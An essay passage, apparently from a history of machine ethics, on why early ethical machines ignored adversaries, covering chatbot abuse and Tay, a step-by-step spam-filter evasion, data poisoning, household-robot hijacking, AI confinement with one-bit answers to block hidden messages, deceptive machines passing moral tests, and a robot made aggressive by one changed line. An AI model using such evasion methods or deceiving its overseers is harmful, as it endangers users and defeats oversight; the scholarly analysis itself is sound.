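Danielson's book appeared two years before Truth-Teller, the oldest system in the survey, which excluded most evolutionary simulations. Allen, Smit and Wallach even gave a 2005 paper the same main title as the book. Yet the systems machine ethicists built contain nothing like the defectors in Danielson's book.

Part of the reason is that Danielson was answering a different question, whether morality is rational. A tournament can test that, but it can't settle what a robot should do when a patient refuses a tablet. A builder who wanted to use his work would first have had to reduce the situation on a hospital ward to a game with two moves. In his encyclopedia article, Danielson described a spectrum from theorists who study simple agents in simple games to people who build moral agents for realistic settings. He also noted that no existing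 multi-agent system was sophisticated enough to understand harm to humans.

The remedies don't transfer easily either. A conditional cooperator protects itself from a cheat by refusing to cooperate. But if a relative lies to the medication robot, the patient suffers, and the robot can't help the patient by withdrawing care.

The same problem arises in Chicken, another game that Danielson and Philipps discuss, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If only one driver swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Philipps observes that a bully does well by being tough with the soft and soft with the tough. A driverless car that must never risk a collision always swerves, so an aggressive driver who knows this scores 3 every time. The car could discourage him only by threatening to crash.

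Builders also had a moral reason not to model their machines on the agents that did well in Danielson's tournament. According to Danielson, such experiments commonly raised the importance of reciprocity and fairness at the expense of altruism. The Andersons wanted machines without the human tendency to favour oneself, and the tournament punishes agents much like that. They could fairly say that a care robot isn't there to win, and that one that exploited trusting patients would be a disgrace whatever its score. But the tournament also showed how a well-meaning agent can make cheating profitable, and that warning applies to care robots even if the reciprocal cooperator is a terrible model for them.

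Later researchers also studied moral agents in games. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that learn from rewards based on different ethical systems and play three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. It measures exploitation, among other outcomes.

### Cause or description

This explanation risks being circular. Saying that builders assumed honest users is almost the same as saying that they did not model dishonest ones. The assumption explains the absence of adversaries only if there is other evidence that builders made it.

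The care systems provide some evidence for this explanation. The Andersons defined their goal as good behaviour by machines towards people, and their examples feature a conscientious health worker and a doctor whom the robot can trust. The assumption of good faith was often accurate for an adviser, since most people who ask for moral advice presumably want a good answer. It would have become dangerous only when somebody had a reason to want a particular verdict.

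Arkin's project is evidence that the cooperative picture was not a general cause of the failure to model adversaries. He can hardly have pictured enemy soldiers as willing partners, yet he too left out adaptive opponents.

Pereira worked in both traditions. With Ari Saptawijaya he wrote logic programs that judge trolley cases, in which nobody tries to deceive the program. With Han he simulated populations full of cheats. The difference more plausibly comes from the methods than from a change in how honest he thought people were, because a game model must specify what the other player will do, whereas a moral case can leave everyone else out. Pereira later treated the two lines of work as separate realms that needed to be connected, and hoped that abilities such as recognising intentions would eventually be built into real robots.

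Danielson thought the choice of method mattered for a similar reason. He argued that people are inclined to favour cooperation, so they need methods that challenge their intuitions. He thought evolutionary simulation could do this because it builds in strong competitive pressure. An ethicist asked to approve a robot's decision about a patient who refuses medication is under no such pressure.

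## Explanation four: no mass public access

Machine ethicists may have left out adversaries because they had never encountered any. If only a machine's makers and a few colleagues ever use it, probably none of its users will want it to fail. Opening it to the public exposes it to huge numbers of strangers, some of them bored or malicious. Machine ethicists don't appear to have offered this reason themselves, so it is another reconstruction. But the makers of early chatbots did open them to the public, and several described what people did.

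### Access, motive and attempts

An attacker has to reach the machine, want it to fail and try often enough to find a weakness. Suppose that people use a machine $n$ times, that a share $h$ of those uses are hostile attempts, and that each hostile attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{hn}.$$

If every use is hostile and each has an illustrative chance $p$ of one in 10,000 of finding a weakness, 20 supervised trials will find one about 0.2% of the time. With 100,000 public attempts, the chance that all of them fail is only about one in 22,000. The chance of finding a weakness exceeds 50% at roughly 7,000 attempts, more than a research team that prepares each case by hand is likely to make. Such a team could test its machine honestly, see no successful attack and conclude that attacks were not much of a problem.

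A real team would find even less, because people running a demonstration usually want it to work. Then $h$ is 0, and so is $P$, however many trials they run.

Real attempts aren't independent. Many people type the same things, so 100,000 public attempts contain far fewer distinct ones. But once one person finds a trick that works, everybody who hears about it can repeat it.

The argument depends much more on $p$. A value of one in 10,000 may suit a machine whose faults are rare, but W.D. endorsed any action if the user entered the right numbers, and Briggs's imaginary operator needed only one new lie to defeat most of the designs. If a hostile tester succeeds half the time, 20 trials will miss the weakness only about once in a million. Too few trials therefore can't explain why nobody reported the problem in machines this easy to fool, but a lack of motive could, since 20 trials won't expose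 a weakness to deception if no tester is trying to deceive the machine.

### ALICE and SmarterChild

The American programmer Richard Wallace built the chatbot ALICE in 1995 and put it on the web. ALICE compares what a user types with about 41,000 stored patterns and prints the reply attached to the best match. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, Wallace explains that the web made a new kind of experiment possible, in which thousands or even millions of people repeatedly test a system.

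ALICE did not learn from these people automatically. A human "botmaster" read the logs of their conversations and rewrote the poor replies. Wallace had considered a program to do this job, but he objected that people are too untrustworthy to teach it: "Many clients try to deliberately sabotage the bot with false information." He compared such a program to a child sent out alone to learn language on the street. His objection is a short threat model, with an adversary, a goal and a method, and the human editor is the defence. ALICE did remember some things users told it, but stored them separately for each user, so a liar could mislead it only in his own conversation.

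ALICE's documentation (Wallace, 2001) also covers an attack on the computer running the program. Botmasters could write replies that executed a command on that computer, for example to look up the time. Wallace urges "extreme care" with this feature because a remote user might manage to run commands too.

Wallace found that a few inputs turn up very often and most turn up rarely, so he wrote replies to the most common ones first. This is an efficient way to reduce average error, but it does little about a rare input that somebody has chosen to cause trouble. If a harmful phrase makes up one message in a million, it will be near the bottom of the botmaster's list, but a chatbot that gets several million messages a day will receive it daily.

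The chatbot SmarterChild did reach a mass public. ActiveBuddy launched it on instant messaging networks in June 2001 to supply news, weather and other information. Woods (2002), in *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM*, reported that it had reached 8 million screen names within a year, and its chief executive put the traffic at more than 4.5 million messages a day. Suppose that one message in 1,000 was a hostile attempt and that one such attempt in 10,000 succeeded. The probability that somebody found a weakness would then be just over a third on any given day and about 96% within a week.

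SmarterChild didn't learn from its users either. Hsu (2025), in *SmarterChild*, a history for the Computer History Museum, explains that people wrote all its replies. Its maker, ActiveBuddy, had expected users to want information, but 97% of them were chatting for fun. Co-founder Peter Levitan said in Motherboard's *A history of SmarterChild* that many conversations seemed to come from "a 16-year-old boy trying to push our envelope". The journalist who interviewed him admitted practising insults on the program as a child, sometimes with friends watching.

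SmarterChild's users gained nothing except amusement, which suggests that a machine isn't safe just because nobody profits from its failure. In the earlier examples from machine ethics, people had more to gain, such as a relative who wants a patient dead or a doctor who wants cover for a decision. A public moral adviser would probably have attracted the same teenagers as SmarterChild, since people misuse even chatbots built for serious purposes. Experience Magazine's *When users get mean these chatbots sass back* (2020) reports that users of a financial chatbot asked it for a date about 2,000 times and for nude pictures more than 1,000 times.

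ActiveBuddy's main defence was modest. Hsu writes that an employee spent a weekend compiling a database of swearwords and writing replies to them, such as "are all humans so rude?" According to *Early AI chatbot*, a page by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, SmarterChild also stopped responding to rude users until they apologised. This was a light penalty, since an apology could be a single word. Hsu adds that the witty replies made SmarterChild more popular, so they may have encouraged the swearing.

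Having so many users still changed how the company behaved. It had to assign people to monitor SmarterChild, and it withdrew the program from AOL's network in 2002 partly because the monitoring had become a distraction. The chief executive told Woods that with 8 million users "you have a responsibility", a point nobody needs to make about a prototype with five users.

By most accounts, Cleverbot and the older Jabberwacky, both by the British developer Rollo Carpenter, stored what people typed and reused it in later conversations, so a user could insert text that a stranger would later read. Wallace had avoided this risk by keeping a human editor. Microsoft ran into it with Tay, the subject of Inquirer's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online*.

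### Santa Claus and the pizza

Hsu argues that human-written replies kept SmarterChild from giving false, dangerous or problematic answers. Writing every reply in advance helps, but another scripted chatbot still failed while children were using it.

In December 2006 Microsoft's *For a Jolly Good Time, Chat With Santa on Windows Live Messenger* (2006) invited children to share their Christmas wishes with an automated Santa Claus. Microsoft switched the program on again a year later. Mintz (2007) reports in *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa*, an Associated Press story, that a reader told the technology news site The Register that his underage nieces had been chatting with Santa about eating pizza when the program brought up oral sex. One of the site's writers then repeatedly invited Santa to eat pizza, and the program eventually replied that it was fun to talk about oral sex but it wanted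 to chat about something else.

The strange wording may explain the fault, because it looks like a stock reply for changing the subject with the name of the unwelcome topic filled in. Consumerist's *Microsoft Releases Dirty Santa Chatbot On Unsuspecting Children!* reproduces an exchange in which the writer had just typed "Eat it", which a crude rule could easily have classed as sexual. If this guess is right, a rule meant to steer children away from sexual talk introduced the topic to a child who was talking about pizza.

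Microsoft's spokesman blamed somebody "pushing this thing to make it do things it wasn't supposed to do". That describes the journalist, who wanted the program to fail and kept trying, but not the nieces, who found the fault by accident, according to their uncle. The same weakness therefore produced a case of benign novelty and then a case of adversarial pressure. Public access helped to reveal it in both cases, because enough children used the program to hit a rare fault, and a journalist then had a reason to reproduce it.

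Microsoft first edited the program. CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List* quotes the company's statement that it had removed language from Santa's "automated script". Consumerist found that the program now answered talk of oral sex with a harmless change of subject. The company still wasn't comfortable and disabled Santa the day after the writer's test. It also told Mintz it hadn't known the language was in the code. People at Microsoft could in principle have read every line of the script before a child saw it, but they would also have had to predict which innocent words might trigger which line. Wallace thought people were "notoriously bad" at this.

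### Research on abusive users

Some researchers did begin to study hostile users once the public could talk to machines. In 2005, the year of the AAAI symposium on machine ethics, Antonella De Angeli, Sheryl Brahnam and Peter Wallis organised a workshop in Rome on the abuse of computers, and a second followed in Montreal in 2006. The blog post *CAN YOU SPEAK ABOUT* (Stern, 2005) quotes the organisers' aims, which were to learn why people abuse computers, how a machine should respond to verbal assaults, and how better design could protect users and restrain the abuse.

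In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) analysed the words in spontaneous conversations with Jabberwacky. Other researchers had argued that people treat computers much as they treat one another, but the pair suspected that the evidence for this too often left out unpleasant users. About 10% of the word stems in their collection were abusive, and about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex. Users also kept asking who was human and who was a machine, and they tested what the program could understand. Tysome, who reported the findings in *Times Higher Education*, noted that Carpenter had programmed Jabberwacky to avoid sexual terms, though this evidently didn't stop users from raising the subject.

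These percentages describe people who chose to visit an entertainment chatbot, so we can't use them to estimate how many patients would insult a medication robot. The machine's design also seems to matter. Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck (2021) examined 283 conversations with Cleverbot and found more verbal aggression and more sexual comments when the program seemed more human. The conversations were naturally occurring, so something else might explain part of the difference. Still, the finding is a little worrying for anyone who wants to build a moral machine that talks like a person.

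Abusing a chatbot is different from attacking it. A boy who swears at SmarterChild is hostile, but he hasn't made it act wrongly and may not be trying to. *Verbal abuse in human-chatterbot conversations* suggests that aggression may be a social norm that people use to set themselves apart from the machine, with the user as master and the chatbot as slave. A user who wants to show he is in charge has no need to search for an input that produces a harmful decision, so a researcher who studies him will learn about insults but very little about false medical records. The people who fed ALICE false information and the writer who tested Santa were much closer to adversaries in the sense that matters for machine ethics.

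The abuse researchers also asked a different moral question. De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, considered whether bullying and sexual harassment of chatbots call for new moral values or ordinary norms are enough. That question is about how people should behave, and Anderson and Anderson had also treated improper use as a matter of human behaviour. A machine ethicist could have agreed with De Angeli's whole article and still seen no reason to change how a machine reasons.

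It is unclear whether machine ethicists read or cited this research. It had no visible effect on the systems they built, since none of the survey's summaries of the 26 early machines describes one designed to cope with an abusive user. The two groups had good reason to talk, because machine ethicists were trying to build machines that act as they should, and the other researchers were studying how a machine should act when a person behaves badly towards it.

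### Public chatbots and public moral machines

The public had AI systems to attack before 2015, so "no public access" is false if it means there were none. Millions of people had used SmarterChild by 2002, and the developers of public chatbots knew that some users would try to break them. Some of these chatbots had simple moral limits. A script that avoids sexual terms makes its chatbot an implicit ethical agent in Moor's classification, like the cash machine.

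The explanation can also mean, much more plausibly, that the public had no *explicit* ethical agents to attack. A stranger would have struggled to use most of the machines in the survey. The survey doesn't record whether anyone put a system on the web, so some programs could have been open to strangers. But nothing on record suggests that any of them had even a thousandth of SmarterChild's users.

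On this second reading, the explanation accounts for the lack of real attacks. It explains less well why researchers didn't imagine attacks or stage their own, because evidence of how strangers behave was easy to get. In a comment on Stern's post, Wallace wrote that some people found it hard to believe at first that their customers would try to break a chatbot on purpose. By then he was charging $999 for the 10,000 patterns that people most often typed to ALICE, and Stern guessed that the top 100 were variants of sexual propositions and insults.

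Wallace warned that a chatbot unprepared for such users "will seem stupid", but its developer can survive that embarrassment and learn from it. A hospital can't let strangers experiment on a medication robot to find its weaknesses, because a failure could kill a patient. The robot's makers would have to recruit people to attack a version that isn't connected to a patient.

Adversarial testing doesn't require mass public access. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, had been recruiting hostile questioners since 1991. Wallace, whose program won its award for the "most human" computer in 2000 and 2001, notes that the judges know they are trying to expose the machines and so talk more aggressively than people normally do. In 2001 ten judges spent about 15 minutes each with every contestant, or two and a half hours of questioning per program. Ten people told to get W.D.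 to approve of something terrible would probably have succeeded within a morning.

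## Few known attacks and a division of labour with security

Machine ethicists could have recruited a few hostile testers without opening their machines to the public. Perhaps they didn't because research on attacks against learned systems was still new, or because they thought attacks were a job for security engineers. Or perhaps they ran so few demanding tests of any kind that hostile ones were unlikely. No machine ethicist seems to have given any of these reasons, so these explanations are reconstructions too.

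### How to get past a spam filter

Email providers began using machine learning to filter spam in the 1990s, and spammers promptly invented tricks to defeat it, according to Ross Anderson and Shumailov, in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*. (Ross Anderson, a security engineer, is not one of the Andersons who built MedEthEx.)

One early trick was to pad an advertisement with innocent words. A simple filter learns a weight for each word from old mail, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of honest mail. It adds up the weights $w_j$ of the words in a message $m$ and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold $t$:

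$$\sum_{j \in m} w_j > t.$$

Suppose that "pills" has a weight of 3, "cheap" 2, "order" 1, and "seminar" and "minutes" −2 each, and that the threshold is 3. The attack then goes like this:

1. The spammer's advertisement contains "cheap", "pills" and "order". It scores 6, so the filter blocks it.
2. He opens an account with the same provider to see which of his messages arrive. He sends himself a shorter version with only "pills" and "order", which scores 4 and narrowly fails.
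3. He sends the short version repeatedly, adding a different ordinary word each time. Any word with a weight of −1 or lower gets it through, so he learns that "seminar" and "minutes" help, though he never sees the weights.
4. He adds both words to the full advertisement, which now scores 2 and arrives. The customer ignores the stray words and reads the offer.

The provider can retrain the filter on the new spam. If this raises the weight of "seminar" to 0, the advertisement scores 4 and the filter blocks it until the spammer finds another word. The same change raises the score of a pharmacologist's invitation to a seminar on cheap pills from 3 to 5, so the filter also blocks the invitation, which it used to let through.

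Researchers soon began to study this contest formally. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated it as a game in which the filter's designer anticipates how a spammer will change his messages. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many test messages an attacker needs to find a small change that gets spam past the filter. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, distinguished attacks that interfere with a system's training from attacks that only probe the finished system. As an example of the first kind, Anderson and Shumailov describe a spammer who uses accounts he controls to mark spam as "not spam", so that the filter learns from his false reports.

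In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* how to construct evasive inputs automatically, rather than by guessing words. They calculated which small changes to an input would move a system's score fastest towards the wrong answer. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, also from 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found barely visible changes to images that made neural networks misclassify them.

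### Old lies and new attacks

Some machine ethicists had more opportunity than others to learn of these attacks. Guarini trained his network on cases about killing in 2006, seven years before the two results on evasion, so he could hardly have tried those methods. When Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee built an agent with a memory of past cases in 2009, Barreno and colleagues had already written about attackers who corrupt the data a system learns from. They could have read about the danger but could easily have missed it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, called robustness against manipulation an ordinary criterion in information security and noted that it seldom appeared in machine learning journals.

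Most early ethical machines, however, were symbolic systems, and deceiving them required no new mathematics. A doctor who wants W.D. to endorse his decision can enter false numbers, because he types in every number himself. A spammer has a harder job, because he has to keep the advertisement readable and discover the filter's weights by trial and error. Lying was also a familiar problem. Kant had discussed lying to a murderer at the door in the eighteenth century, and Briggs's 2012 analysis of how an operator could lie to a machine cited no research on spam.

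Security researchers also did not always wait for an attack before studying it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), an organisation concerned with the risks of very advanced AI, gave the example of *covert channels*, which are ways of passing information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of a program's activity. Researchers had studied them successfully decades before anyone saw one used in the wild. MIRI was defending early research on the safety of future AI, but its example also weakens the excuse that machine ethicists had too few known attacks to learn from.

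The field's youth explains why nobody ran a gradient-based attack on an ethical machine in 2006, but not why nobody tried entering a false number.

### Accidents and intent

Engineers commonly distinguish *safety*, which concerns accidents, from *security*, which concerns people who intend harm. Anderson and Shumailov illustrate both with a delivery drone. A parachute that may save bystanders when a motor fails is a safety measure. Security involves stopping someone from taking over the drone remotely and using it to kill people. The distinction resembles the one between benign novelty and adversarial pressure, but it also separates two professions with their own training and methods.

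A machine ethicist could reasonably have left security to the specialists. An intruder who steals a care robot's password can drive it into furniture whether or not it was designed to act ethically, and a philosopher is unlikely to know the best way to protect the password. AAAI's description of the 2005 symposium, which assigned hacking to computer ethics, suggests that the founders of machine ethics did see attacks as outside their subject.

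Security engineers had a blind spot too. Anderson and Shumailov explain that these engineers usually begin by *authenticating* people (checking who they are), and so have avoided thinking about the general public. This doesn't work for a driverless taxi in Naples or Delhi, where people walk into the road and raise a hand to slow the traffic, because the taxi can't check the identity of every pedestrian.

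Authentication doesn't help the medication robot much either, because the hostile relative may have a valid password. Security engineers have methods for this, and sometimes assume that users are hostile, as with cash machines, or that there are "wicked insiders". But they can't apply those methods until somebody asks them to and somebody who understands the robot's ethics tells them which false entries would matter. This won't happen if each profession assumes that the other is dealing with the relative.

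### Three robots from the shop

A study in 2009 made the problem hard to overlook. Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009), in *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots*, bought three robots and looked for ways to abuse them:

- The Rovio, a $350 webcam on wheels, sent its owner's username and password without encryption. Anyone who could reach it over the network could watch and listen through it, even if the owner had set a password.
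- The Spykee, a $300 "spy" toy for children, protected remote logins better but didn't verify who was at the other end. The researchers put a computer between the user and the robot, impersonated each to the other, and collected what they needed to log in. The toy chimed when somebody logged in, but an intruder could immediately turn the volume down.
- The RoboSapien V2, which cost about $250, obeyed an infrared remote control and could pick up small objects. It didn't transmit pictures, and the researchers found no meaningful attack that used it alone.

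Denning and colleagues then used the robots together. The RoboSapien picked up a set of keys and held them in front of the Rovio's camera, so that a distant intruder could have copies made from the picture. They did not make a key themselves. They pointed out that a manufacturer could examine its own robot carefully and still miss this problem, because the attack depends on what else is in the house.

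Their discussion of future robots comes close to the concerns of machine ethics. An intruder might use a robot to trip an unsteady elderly person, or play voices that confuse someone with dementia. A robot might also do harm by neglecting an essential task, "such as moving an impaired person or dispensing medication". The Andersons had described EthEl, their medication robot, a year earlier.

The two groups knew of each other's work. Denning and colleagues cite Susan Anderson on Asimov's laws and Arkin on armed robots, and they remark that researchers evaluate the perception of safety in a "non-adversarial context". In November 2009 the blog Moral Machines (2009), run by Wallach and Allen (2012), two of the founders of machine ethics, reprinted the study's abstract, adding only a line about where the bloggers had found it. One blog post doesn't show what the rest of the field read, but the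 abstract mentions robots for elder care, so at least some machine ethicists had an opportunity to connect the subjects.

The study also weakens the case for leaving attacks to security engineers, because hardly any of them were working on household robots. Denning and colleagues knew of so little research on the subject that they called the gap a "marked void". IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Can Use Your Robot to Cause You Harm* noted that robot designs generally lacked security features and described this as understandable, because price matters so much to a robot's success. If machine ethicists left attacks on home robots to security engineers in 2005, probably no one was working on the problem.

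Even in 2009, robot security research didn't quite overlap with machine ethics. Denning and colleagues drew up questions for designers about a robot's movement, sensors, communications, users and surroundings, but didn't ask whether somebody could exploit the principles by which it makes decisions. They had little reason to, since a remote user steered the Rovio and the Spykee and neither robot made moral decisions. That question would have had to come from somebody who knew about both machine ethics systems such as EthEl and security problems such as stolen passwords.

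### The same line in another field

Researchers outside machine ethics later drew a similar boundary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, set out an influential research agenda for machine learning that was limited to *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The paper listed security and deliberate abuse as separate questions.

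"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the problem of a system meeting conditions unlike those of its training. For example, a cleaning robot learns its job in an office and then behaves dangerously on a factory floor. The new setting is unfamiliar, but nobody chose it to make the robot fail. A test for this problem would put the robot in different buildings, but might never include an employee who wants it to ruin a colleague's desk.

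"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016, too late to have influenced machine ethicists before 2015, but it suggests that people who study a machine's own mistakes readily set attackers aside, whether they come from philosophy or from machine learning. Unlike the early machine ethicists, Amodei and colleagues said they were leaving out attacks and could cite existing research on them. Their readers therefore know that an attacker might defeat a system that meets all its requirements. Summaries of early ethical machines don't generally include such a warning.

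### When nobody tests very hard

The simplest of these explanations is the shortage of demanding tests, measured earlier. Attacks aren't yet useful to a researcher who has tried a program on three example cases. If the program can't yet handle an honest patient, learning that it also fails with a dishonest one adds little.

Machine ethics was immature in this respect even after 2015. Charisi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people had only recently begun to apply formal verification, such as model checking, to ethical questions, and that intentional misuse was "often overlooked". The standards a regulator might use to judge a machine's ethics did not yet exist. Since the field was behind on several kinds of evaluation, the lack of adversary modelling may not need a special explanation.

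But a lack of testing can explain the absence of attackers only in the half of the early systems that had neither a test nor a proof. If it were the whole cause, we would expect at least some evaluations of the other half to include attackers. None on record do, although 13 systems are too few to settle the matter.

A test can also be demanding without being adversarial. Charisi and colleagues note that engineers already had well-established ways to test robots for safety and reliability, including methods that generate a wide range of practical situations, partly at random. Suppose a robot's decision depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, each of which raises or lowers a score, and the robot fails for only one of the 1,048,576 combinations, the one with the lowest score. A tester who tries 10,000 random combinations has just under a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker who can see the score can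 change one fact at a time, keep each change that lowers the score, and find the failure after trying at most 20 changes.

More of the usual testing would have taught machine ethicists much more about how their systems performed in ordinary use, but it would not have produced this attacker unless somebody had deliberately looked for failures.

### When the machine is the adversary

Some writers did urge people working on ethical machines to look for failures on purpose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy criticised the field most directly. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he complained that most of its papers merely argued about which moral convictions to give machines. He thought no moral code could satisfy everybody, because people disagree about ethics. Like Allen, Varner and Zinser, he also considered human-like moral performance too low a standard for a machine.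 He wanted machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" instead of ones that debate right and wrong.

He borrowed one of his main proposals from computer security. A team would confine a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, so that it could not exchange unauthorised information with the outside world. People would ask it only "safe questions", which they could eventually answer without its help. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cures for cancer, each needing three years of testing, could ask the AI which to try first. If the answer is wrong, the scientist loses three years but still finds the cure. The answer also takes only one bit, which leaves the AI almost no room to hide a message.

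This is a proper threat model, but its adversary is the AI, which might deceive people. In Briggs's thought experiment, a person lies to a robot. The other dangers Yampolskiy lists are bugs, faulty hardware and short circuits, and no human attacker appears in the chapter. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a longer version of the argument, come a little closer to considering one. They mention malware and software agents that disguise their identity, but mainly as practice for dealing with more powerful AI. They also point out that a moral Turing test measures whether a machine can predict people's moral answers, not whether it is motivated to act on them, so a deceptive machine could pass. This is an excellent objection to machine ethicists' favourite kind of test, but the adversary is again the machine.

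In an interview with MIRI, Yampolskiy compared safety engineering to product design, where the question is whether the system strictly follows its specification. The medication robot that receives a false harm figure of 1 follows its specification, but the patient still doesn't get help. He said in the same interview that all programs "can be hacked", but only in a list of reasons why no system can be perfectly safe. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) later set a stricter standard for AI safety than for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to prevent every one, which he considers impossible.

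By 2016 Yampolskiy had given human attackers a much larger role. His classification that year of the ways AI can become dangerous, reproduced in Yampolskiy (2023), includes deliberate acts by hackers, criminals, governments and cults.

MIRI's 2013 post *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* made a criticism that fits the missing adversaries even better. It complained that much of the literature on "machine ethics" and the safety of advanced AI addressed the question "How will this solution work?" when it should have addressed "How will this solution fail?" The post takes its title from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. His example was a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, which he thought of painting on somebody else's valuables before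 calling the police.

Schneier's trick would work on a robot that returns lost property to whoever has marked it. MIRI's own example has no thief. In it, a proposed AI only gives written answers, choosing whichever one it predicts will achieve the user's goal. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die soon, because it predicts that this answer will lead him to kill himself, which would remove the disease at no cost. The patient is honest and the AI does not aim to hurt him, but it chooses a terrible way to do what he asked.

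MIRI had adopted the security professional's habit of looking for failures and applied it to AI systems themselves. *AI safety mindset* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares the intelligent adversaries in computer security, who look for any flaw, with AI systems that may be cleverer than we are and may pursue their goals in ways nobody foresaw. Focusing on such systems was sensible for people who expected superintelligence. But Tadayoshi Kohno, one of the researchers who tested the household robots, had argued in 2009 that people paid a great deal of attention to robots turning evil, and that bad people using robots were the greater and nearer danger.

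Bostrom and Yudkowsky did describe a human attacker, though only in one paragraph. They wrote that a machine that scans airline luggage for bombs has to withstand people who deliberately search for flaws in it, and imagined a shape that, placed next to a pistol, would stop the scanner from recognising the pistol. But they treated resisting such an attacker as part of the machine doing its job well. They discussed the attacker under the heading of ethics, alongside transparency and responsibility, and counted "incorruptibility" among the things society should require of a machine that takes over human judgment.

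## What happened when conditions changed after 2015

Several conditions that may have kept adversaries out of machine ethics changed soon after 2015. If one of them explains the omission, researchers should have paid more attention to adversaries after it changed.

| Supposed cause | Change that should bring adversaries in | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Roots in moral philosophy | People with other training join, especially from security | Philosophers bring in attackers unprompted |
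| Symbolic systems in controlled settings | Learned systems, or machines outside the laboratory | Attackers first appear in work on rule-based laboratory machines |
| Trust in users | A less trusting picture of users and makers | Suspicion grows and nobody studies attackers |
| No public access | Release to the public | Attackers first appear in work on machines the public can't use |
| Few known attacks, and security left to specialists | Published attacks, or specialists who take part | Researchers add attackers without either |

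The test is weak, because there is only one history to look at and much of it happened within about two years.

### Sixteen hours in March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later. Users had quickly taught it to make morally objectionable statements. Charisi and colleagues use Tay to show that people can manipulate a system just by interacting with it, and that they don't necessarily need technical knowledge to do so.

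Peter Lee of Microsoft Research blamed a coordinated attack by some users and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky were less forgiving in a 2017 article whose title begins *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, arguing that developers carry an extra burden of care when they let software learn directly from the public. The warning was old, since ALICE's author had refused to let his chatbot learn automatically for exactly this reason.

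Tay was a learned system open to the public, so its failure fits two of the predictions equally well. By most accounts, though, Tay made some of its worst statements when users got it to repeat their own words. A scripted chatbot with a repeat function would have had the same weakness, so for those statements, exposure to hostile strangers mattered more than learning.

Tay was also not an attempt at machine ethics. Nobody had given it duties to weigh or principles to apply, so its failure was not evidence of how well moral reasoning stands up to attack. Machine ethicists could still have taken it as a reminder that such attacks happen.

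### One changed line

Eleven weeks after Tay's release, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) reported three experiments that turned an ethical robot into an unethical one. The paper introduces the idea with a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Walter, a robot with X-ray vision, helps the player by pointing to the right cup.

In the laboratory version, two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, shared a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two spots on the floor that served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. One robot stood in for the human and set off towards a button. Only the other robot, the assistant, knew which button was correct.

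About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, or pointing at the left or right button. It chose among them as follows:

1. It inferred the human's goal from the direction in which she was moving.
2. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It assumed that they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other, and that the human would go wherever it pointed.
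3. It scored each predicted outcome for the human and for itself, and combined the two scores into one value.
4. It carried out the action with the highest value, provided that the best and worst values differed by more than 0.2.

The score depends on $d$, the final distance in metres from the wrong button:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}.$$

Anyone who ends on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and anyone who ends a metre away from it scores almost 1. The three experiments differ only in which value the assistant maximises, where $q_h$ is the human's score and $q_r$ is the assistant's.

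| Version | Value | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the correct button, and she switches |
| Competitive | $q_r$ | Assistant goes there itself and blocks her | Assistant goes to the correct button and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Assistant points to the wrong button, and she switches | Assistant does nothing |

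Vanderelst and Winfield changed a single line of code to turn their ethical robot into an aggressive one. The aggressive version needs everything the ethical one needs, including a prediction of what the human will do and an estimate of what she wants, but a minus sign makes it use this information against her. They concluded that building an ethical robot also makes an unethical one easier to build.

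The "human" in these trials was a robot programmed to follow the assistant's advice. The experiments show how little of the program an attacker has to change, but not how well the altered assistant would deceive a person, who would presumably stop listening after losing several games this way. They also did not test security, since Vanderelst and Winfield owned the code and did not have to break into anything.

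Even so, this went further than anything recorded for the 26 early systems. Vanderelst and Winfield built and ran the corrupted machine, while earlier writers had at most imagined one. They did not model an adversary, though, because the person who edits the line makes only one move.

### Whether Tay prompted the experiments

The question behind the robot experiments predates Tay, although only eleven weeks separate the two. In a blog post also called *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, Winfield (2016) traces it to 2014, when the BBC presenter Justin Webb asked him in a radio interview whether somebody who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. Winfield thought the answer was obviously yes, but he didn't realise at the time how easy it would be.

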